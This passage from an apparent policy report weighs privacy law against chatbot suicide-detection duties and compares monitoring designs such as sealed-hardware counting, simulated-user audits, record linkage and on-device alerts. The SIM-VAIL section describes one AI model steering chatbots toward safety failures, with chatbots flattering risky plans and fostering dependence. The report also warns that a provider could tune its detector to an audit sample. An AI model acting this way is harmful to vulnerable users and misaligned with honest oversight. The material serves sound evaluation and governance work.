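Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects health information that HIPAA does not cover. This includes mental health information that a company infers with an algorithm, and the act treats making the inference as collecting the information. A company generally needs the person's consent to collect it, unless the collection is necessary for a product or service the person requested. Washington's chatbot law nevertheless requires operators to detect suicidal users. An operator that labels Maya suicidal to comply with that law creates protected health data about her, much as it would under the GDPR.

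Hanson argues that safety laws push companies to analyse conversations heavily and retain sensitive data, while privacy laws require them to collect less. Connecticut's privacy law also protects inferences drawn from such analysis, and Oregon's chatbot law covers a user's "intent", which an operator may have to infer from indirect signs. Hanson adds that laws such as Vermont's H 814, which lets people withdraw consent, could leave developers without examples from the people most at risk.

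The conflict seems manageable for detection itself. Tobey and colleagues note that states usually require operators to have a crisis protocol before they can offer a chatbot. An operator in Washington can therefore argue that detection is necessary for the service Maya requested, because offering the chatbot without detection would be illegal. Courts also try to interpret conflicting laws so that both can apply, and often give priority to the newer and more specific one. Connecticut's privacy law is easier to reconcile because it expressly allows companies to comply with other laws and to take immediate steps to protect someone's life.

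Washington's act has no comparable general exception for legal duties or emergencies. It has one for preventing illegal activity, which might cover a threat to shoot someone but not a suicide plan, because suicide is not a crime. The argument from necessity also weakens as the operator does more with the label:

- Showing Maya a hotline number requires detection but no lasting record.
- Alerting her sister shares health data. Maya's consent covers this if she has named her sister as a contact, but otherwise it is hard to justify as part of the service she requested.
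- Keeping her conversation to train a better detector is useful to the operator and perhaps to other users, but the chatbot can answer Maya without it.

Washington's act excludes data used in public-interest research if an ethics board or similar independent body approves and oversees the work. A provider may be able to use this exclusion to test its detector or estimate how common suicidal thoughts are in a population.

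Hanson's claim that safety laws require companies to retain health data is only partly right. An operator could comply with SB 243 by showing the notice, adding one to a counter and deleting the label. Adam's Law does require some records, and testing a detector requires keeping a sample of labelled conversations, at least temporarily.

The California committee replied to industry that large companies already detect suicidal users. This partly answers the privacy objection, because counting notices that a company already sends adds almost no intrusion. But it doesn't show that the existing detection is lawful, and it doesn't address the new intrusion on users of a small app that begins scanning conversations only because the law requires it.

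Industry groups fought SB 243 mainly over its scope and cost. The privacy concern that TechNet's coalition raised was about age checks, which it called intrusive. Adam's Law lets operators avoid checking ages if they give every user the main protections meant for children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected on free speech grounds. It accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but argued that a duty to maintain a "protocol" was too vague a way to regulate speech.

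Hanson suggests that human reviewers could evaluate cases that software may miss, and wants legislators to give companies clearer legal protection when they try to balance safety and privacy. That protection could be narrow: Washington could let operators infer that someone is suicidal to show a referral and compile the total they must report, but require consent for any other use of the inference and set a deadline for deleting it.

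## The systems compared, and the designs open to AI providers

The eight cases all involve information that people would rather keep private, but the rules for handling it had little in common.

| Case | Task | How identifiable | Legal basis | Overseer | Limits on reuse | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US HIV registers | Counting, some reaching | Names held by states, codes sent to the CDC | State reporting laws | Health departments and legislatures | Vary by state | Better counts, no clear gain in reaching partners |
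| English suicide and self-harm records | Counting, linking | Identifiable records, published totals | Mostly section 251 approval | Confidentiality Advisory Group | New approval for a new purpose | Earlier follow-up after discharge, effect on deaths unclear |
| Facebook and Samaritans Radar | Reaching | Named accounts | No specific mandate, disputed in Europe | Data protection regulators in Europe | Few published | Counts of police visits, no outcomes |
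| OpenAI's estimates | Counting | Accounts analysed, percentages published | No public mandate | No independent body | Company policy | Better replies in company tests |
| Anthropic's Clio | Counting, finding patterns | Group summaries, but staff can trace accounts in safety investigations | Privacy policy | Anthropic, with one outside privacy test | Company settings | Published findings, no measured health benefit |
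| Crisis Text Line and the ChatGPT logs in court | None of the three | Text without direct identifiers | Terms of use, court order | Charity's board, judges | Contract, protective order | None for users' health |
| ChatGPT's alerts | Reaching | Named account and contact | Adults' consent, linked accounts for teenagers | OpenAI's own reviewers | Company policy | No outcome data |
| US state chatbot laws | Counting referrals, some reaching | Users scanned, totals reported | Statute | State agencies, later auditors in California | Some, mainly for children | Too early to tell |

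There is no good evidence that any of the eight systems reduced deaths. They differ more in whether outsiders can find out how reliable their data are. The CDC and two states tested the HIV codes against a named register and published the failures, and English officials list the police forces whose data are incomplete. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its estimates in this way.

The systems that held more identifying data did not reliably bring more benefit, so the amount held should depend on the task. England's inquiry needs names to find the hospital that treated someone, and an alert needs a recipient, but a count needs only a random code for each account.

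Several of these collections were also used for a second purpose. Health departments compared virus sequences from treatment tests, Crisis Text Line shared messages with a software company, and newspapers obtained ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case. English researchers reused suicide records, but only after an independent group reviewed their request.

### Counting suicidal users

A provider that wants to publish a weekly total needs to run a detector, count each account only once, correct for the detector's errors and add a little random noise to protect the people counted. Measuring those errors is the hard part, because someone has to read conversations to do it.

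Outside auditors could read a sample of conversations in a secure research environment, so that no conversation leaves the provider. The auditors should draw the sample themselves, because a provider that knew which conversations they would read could tune its detector to those. Missed cases take the most work to find. In the earlier example, only 120,000 of the almost 795 million unflagged people were missed cases, so a random sample of 2,000 unflagged people would probably contain none.

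Auditors can focus on the users the detector is most likely to have missed. Suppose 100,000 of the missed users are among the 4 million people who scored just below its threshold. Reading the conversations of 2,000 of those people, chosen at random, would turn up about 50 missed users, enough to estimate the number in that group to within about 28%. A further sample of people with lower scores would help detect a large number of misses there.

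Google has built a system for analyzing data that no human should read. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how the company studies transcripts from Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones, if the user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". The method, confidential federated analytics, runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

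1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the noise they must add.
2. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy and the software holding the decryption keys appear in a public log. Google therefore cannot quietly give some phones a weaker policy.
3. The key-holding software, which also runs in sealed hardware, releases keys only to the listed programs.
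4. A language model reads one transcript at a time and answers a set question, such as what the topic is.
5. Another program adds up the answers, adds the noise and releases only the totals.

The same design could count chatbot users like Maya. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon), a Google engineer puts the capacity of one run at roughly 100,000 inputs. If 0.15% of users were suicidal, a random sample of 100,000 users would include about 150 of them, and the estimate would usually fall between 0.13% and 0.17%. With an epsilon of 1, the privacy setting in Google's published Recorder example, the noise on a simple count would usually be less than three people.

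The detector would probably be the weaker part. Google's production runs use a four-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors, because speed and memory limit what fits inside the sealed hardware. A model this small might detect "I want to die" but miss a vaguer remark. The hardware has weaknesses too. Tandon acknowledges known attacks on current chips. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) warns that the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes could leak information. Its design also assumes that the chip maker does not collude with the provider.

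Lagzdin and Ramage describe the privacy guarantee as covering each user, but according to the technical paper, the system currently protects each upload separately. This difference matters more for mental health than for voice memos. As with Urania, Maya would have weaker protection if her phone sent three conversations separately, unless the provider limited her to one upload per period. Google plans to let the system group uploads by person.

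The access policy also fixes the noise, but Google can change the question it asks the model without changing the policy, because the noise hides any individual's answer whatever the question is. That protects Maya from exposure, but she may have agreed only to help improve a transcription app, not to have suicidal remarks counted. A provider could also write the permitted questions into the policy, so that anyone reading the public log would notice a new one.

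Google hopes to add noisy clustering, similar to the method in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025). This could reveal subjects that nobody had listed in advance. A system on sealed hardware would still need an audited sample, because auditors cannot check the model's labels without reading the conversations. They would need a separate group of users who agree to let them read their conversations.

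### Testing the chatbot with simulated users

A provider can find out how its chatbot treats a suicidal or delusional person by having another AI model play that person, without using real users' conversations.

The largest demonstration is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) present in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as approval for a risky plan or an exclusive bond with the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations.

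The simulated user had instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure. It stopped when it judged it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply on 13 kinds of mental health risk, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole.

Lower scores were better, and they were worst for users with psychosis or mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Among the six aims, seeking dependence, glorifying distress and asking for help with risky actions produced some of the worst replies. Replies also became more concerning as conversations went on, so a test of single replies would have missed much of the problem. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed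 by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst.

The winning model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also played the users and scored the individual replies, and a closely related model scored the whole conversations, which could have biased the results in its favour. Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's average score rose to 1.9. They say this rules out favouritism as an explanation for its lead. But they compared the new score with the other models' old scores, which Claude had given, so the check is reassuring but not conclusive.

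The clinical validation is also more modest than the title suggests. Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the software's (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was lower, at 0.41. The software is therefore about as good as a second clinician, but clinicians often disagree on this question.

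In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next five replies scored about 0.4 points better on the ten-point scale, a small but lasting gain.

A provider cannot use these scores to estimate how many people its chatbot harms. The simulated users tried to provoke failures, which most real users don't do. The researchers also tested the underlying models through developer interfaces, without the instructions, memory and safety filters of the consumer products, so the tests did not include features such as ChatGPT's safety summaries and alerts. Ten exchanges are too few to show whether someone becomes dependent over months.

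The method is still the best value of any design here for checking a chatbot's behaviour. It puts no user's privacy at risk, and an outside body can run it without asking the provider for data. It should use the real product, with profiles that the provider has not seen. Independence also needs attention. The British government's AI Security Institute helped fund SIM-VAIL, while Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs one of the lead researchers. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine chatbots tested.

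### Linking chats to later harm

Simulated users don't go on to attempt suicide, so researchers need real people's records to learn whether heavy chatbot use precedes an attempt. The least intrusive way to get those records is to ask people's permission. A university could recruit a cohort, a group of people it follows for years, and ask to study their chatbot use, send them questionnaires and look up their hospital records. It could also recruit people who don't use chatbots, who are missing from a provider's logs.

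The main difficulty is cohort size. At England's recent rate, a cohort of 100,000 people would have about 11 suicides a year, too few to compare heavy and light users. Hospital visits for self-harm are much more common, so a study could use them to compare the two groups sooner.

People can also donate their chat histories. Several chatbots let users download their conversations, and European law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. A program on Maya's computer could remove names and let her delete anything she wanted to keep private before she sent the rest. Donation works across several chatbots, and no provider chooses the sample. But volunteers differ from other users, deleted chats are missing, and the sister Maya writes about has not agreed to the donation. Families could donate the chat history of someone who has died if they can find it.

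Researchers can connect chats with hospital records through a trusted third party that sees names but no health information. Suppose Maya joins a study of whether people who talk to a chatbot most nights are more likely to need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year.

1. An independent group approves the question and the list of fields. Adding a field later requires a new approval.
2. Maya consents and gives her name, date of birth and postcode, since her account may hold only an email address. The provider sends these to the third party with a code, P17. It must send the details of every participant, because a list of flagged users alone would reveal who had seemed suicidal.
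3. The health service sends the third party the same details for all its registered patients, each with its own code. Maya's is H52. The list does not show who has been to hospital.
4. The third party finds that P17 and H52 are the same person and sends only that pair of codes to a secure research environment. It asks the health service to supply the record for H52.
5. The provider sends the environment P17 with Maya's weekly minutes of use, her number of late-night chats and any suicide flags. The health service sends H52 with the month of any visit for self-harm. Neither sends any text.
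6. Software in the environment joins the two records and replaces both codes with a new one. Analysts work on the joined records, and staff check every table before it leaves.

| | Name, birth date, postcode | Chat measures | Hospital visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health service | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trusted third party | Yes | No | No |
| Analysts | No | Yes | Yes |

The health service can tell from the request in step 4 that Maya is taking part, so the consent form should state this. The provider must never receive the joined file, even without names, because it could compare the weekly minutes with its own logs, recognise Maya's account and learn that she had been to hospital.

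Errors in matching can also hide a harm. Suppose that 40 in 10,000 heavy users and 20 in 10,000 light users go to hospital. If the third party misses 40% of the matches for heavy users, perhaps because they move house more often, and 10% for light users, the study will count only 24 heavy users and 18 light users. Heavy users' risk will appear to be a third higher than light users', when it is double. Researchers should therefore test the matching on people whose records they have already connected by hand.

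Even perfect linkage would not separate cause from effect. A provider could help by introducing a safety change to a random half of the consenting participants in January and to the rest in July. Any difference in hospital visits between the two groups from January to July would be good evidence about the effect of that change.

### Reaching people from their own device

An alert can bypass the provider. A small model on Maya's phone could scan what she types, show her a crisis line and offer to call her sister. If she had named her sister as a contact in advance, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature allows, and had agreed to automatic messages, the phone could send her sister one. The provider would not learn that Maya was suicidal, and no employee would read her words.

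Detection on the phone is less accurate. Cheu and colleagues note that models small enough to run on a phone are less capable and can slow the phone down. No reviewer would be there to dismiss flags raised by song lyrics or fiction. If only 21% of flags were correct, as in the earlier example, a flag could justify a message to a relative the user has chosen, but barely a police visit. A phone without human review should therefore contact people the user has chosen, not the police.

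The phone has an advantage over a distant reviewer because it can check with Maya immediately. It could tell her that it will message her sister in ten minutes unless she cancels. That would stop many false alarms, but it would also let someone who had decided to die stop the alert. Maya could choose whether to allow cancellation when she names her sister as her contact, at a time when she is well.

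On-device detection also fails people who use a chatbot on a borrowed computer and people who have not named a contact. Without a contact, the phone can show a helpline but cannot alert anyone. An abusive partner who has Maya's passcode could add himself as her contact, so the phone should regularly remind her who is on the list.

### Chats that the provider cannot read

Some providers are giving up the ability to read conversations. Google's Private AI Compute runs AI models on sealed hardware in its data centres. Google says that administrators cannot access the processing and that user data are decrypted only inside the protected system. Cheu and colleagues also cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for AI tools in WhatsApp, which differ in how much outsiders can inspect. People can go further by running a freely downloadable model on their own computer, so that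 no company receives the chat.

A developer that cannot see users' content can miss failures in its own product. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* gives the example of a translation model that struggles with new slang in one region without its developer noticing. A chatbot could likewise fail to understand new slang for self-harm without its developer noticing.

A detector inside the sealed system can still contribute to a noisy total of suicidal users, and another counter can record how often the chatbot showed a crisis line. These counts might be enough for California's annual report, although the law does not specify whether noisy numbers are acceptable. Providers can still test the model with simulated users, since this does not require users' logs, and volunteers can donate their chats if their device keeps a copy.

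This design has other drawbacks. Auditors can test the detector only on volunteers' conversations, and volunteers may write differently from other users. Nobody can review a flag before an alert goes out. If doctors discover a new online challenge in June, the provider cannot search May's conversations for it and can only start counting from the day it adds a question about it. After a death, the conversation may exist only on a locked phone. If the model runs on someone's own laptop, nobody receives even the totals, and researchers would have to rely on surveys or on coroners and clinicians asking about chatbot use. England's inquiry already asks about suicide-related internet use and could add a question on chatbots.

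For someone who would otherwise tell nobody, a chat that no employee can read may be worth these losses. But unreadable chats also protect the provider, because courts and researchers cannot obtain records the provider does not have. Providers could reasonably be required to agree on a fixed set of noisy counts with an outside body before launching such a service, because they may be unable to reconstruct the counts later.

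### Who could oversee the work

Research ethics boards, the most familiar overseers, can refuse a badly designed study. OpenAI obtained a board's approval for its randomised trial of ChatGPT. But a board normally judges one study at a time, cannot make a company release data, and may never see the routine monitoring that a provider runs on its own logs. In the United States, much of that monitoring does not require board review.

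The European Health Data Space has far stronger powers. This EU law lets researchers and public bodies reuse health data held by others, and the text published on EUR-Lex requires each member state to name at least one health data access body by 26 March 2027. Most duties to supply data begin in March 2029. An access body decides whether a request serves a permitted purpose, such as public health surveillance or research, and if so orders the holder to supply the data. The holder normally has three months to deliver. If the holder obstructs the request, the access body can fine it for each day of delay. Fines for other breaches can reach €10 million or 2% of the holder's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

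Users get anonymous data if that is enough for their purpose. Otherwise they get coded records, and only the access body or a trusted third party may hold the key, much as in the linkage described above. They work in a secure research environment and can take out only data that identify nobody. Anyone who tries to identify a person from the data can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. The law bans using the data for advertising, insurance decisions or developing products designed to create addiction. The ban on addictive products would rule out mining records of dependence to make a chatbot more compelling.

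People can opt out without giving a reason, although a country may override this for certain public health work. If analysts find something significant about someone's health, they must tell the access body, which informs the organisation that supplied the data. That organisation can then tell the person or their doctor under national law. A linking study could therefore lead to someone being contacted, but far too slowly for an emergency, because getting a permit and then the data can take eight months even without extensions.

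Whether the law covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot is for. It applies to health organisations and to companies that make either products for the health sector or "wellness applications", meaning software that its maker intends for personal health information or care. An app sold as a mental health companion probably qualifies, unless the company is small enough to be exempt. A general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't qualify, even if more people confide in it.

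The system is also untested for requests of this kind. Spain's portal has been running since February and lists more than 330 datasets, according to the Spanish government's open data site, datos.gob.es (2026). But the European Patients' Forum's *European Health Data Space implementation* (2026) raises concerns about how the access bodies will issue permits, and Quinn (2026), in *Why Health Data Access Bodies risk becoming Europe's weakest link*, fears that these bodies could be the system's weak point.

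On 31 August 2026, the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot to be designated a very large online search engine under another EU law, the Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses to society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list serious harm to mental wellbeing among the risks these researchers may study.

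A researcher applies to the national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain why it will not. It can also require the researcher to work in a secure environment. The company can ask for changes, for instance because encryption prevents it from seeing the data, but commercial interests alone do not justify automatic refusal.

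It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, which Maya's conversations may not involve. They think that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but nobody has settled this. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the Act has no separate category for very large AI services. These duties do not apply to chatbots with fewer than 45 million users in the EU.

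Researchers and companies may also disagree about what data researchers can request. The Act never defines "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering only anonymous, predefined totals. Totals are often the right thing to release about suicidal conversations, but researchers who must accept the company's own categories cannot check how it defines a case. There is little experience with such requests yet. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes a meeting that the Commission and national regulators held with companies to support the first ones.

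At the end of 2026, no institution has clear power over the full range of chatbot conversations. A government could fill the gap with an approval group for chat data, modelled on England's Confidentiality Advisory Group but able to order providers to hand over data as well as to permit its use. Its members would need to include people who have been suicidal, as well as statisticians and lawyers. The group would approve each new question, send auditors to test detectors, and publish its decisions along with a log of every analysis, as OpenSAFELY does for English health records. It would also need to be backed by law, because a provider can dismiss a panel it appoints.

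### Cost, state access and corporate control

Some of these measures are expensive, and companies will object to the cost, especially for small providers. But counting harms costs much less than reaching the people affected. Auditors would need about 830 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person, to read 10,000 conversations at five minutes each. Reviewing every suicidal ChatGPT user would take more than 3,200 full-time staff. Small companies could begin with simulated users and share one third party for any data linkage. The European health law also lets access bodies charge researchers for the cost of preparing data, including costs to the data holder.

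The fear that the state will get hold of the records is harder to answer. A file connecting chats with hospital visits would interest police and immigration authorities, and the European Health Data Space does not apply when authorities process data to investigate crime, so rules on research use are not enough. The third party should delete names as soon as the study no longer needs them, and the law that permits the linkage should forbid using its records against the people in them. With on-device detection, the risk is instead that a government could order companies to make phones look for political speech rather than suicidal remarks. Publishing the code in a public log, as Google does with its analytics, would help people notice such a change but would not stop a government from ordering it.

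Sealed hardware can also make a company's monitoring look independent when the company still controls it. Google's system lets outsiders verify how it processed the data, but Google still chooses the questions and decides which results to publish. A provider could run a count that fully protects privacy and still withhold a result it disliked. To prevent this, the approval group should write the case definition and receive the totals at the same time as the provider, and the publication date should be set beforehand.
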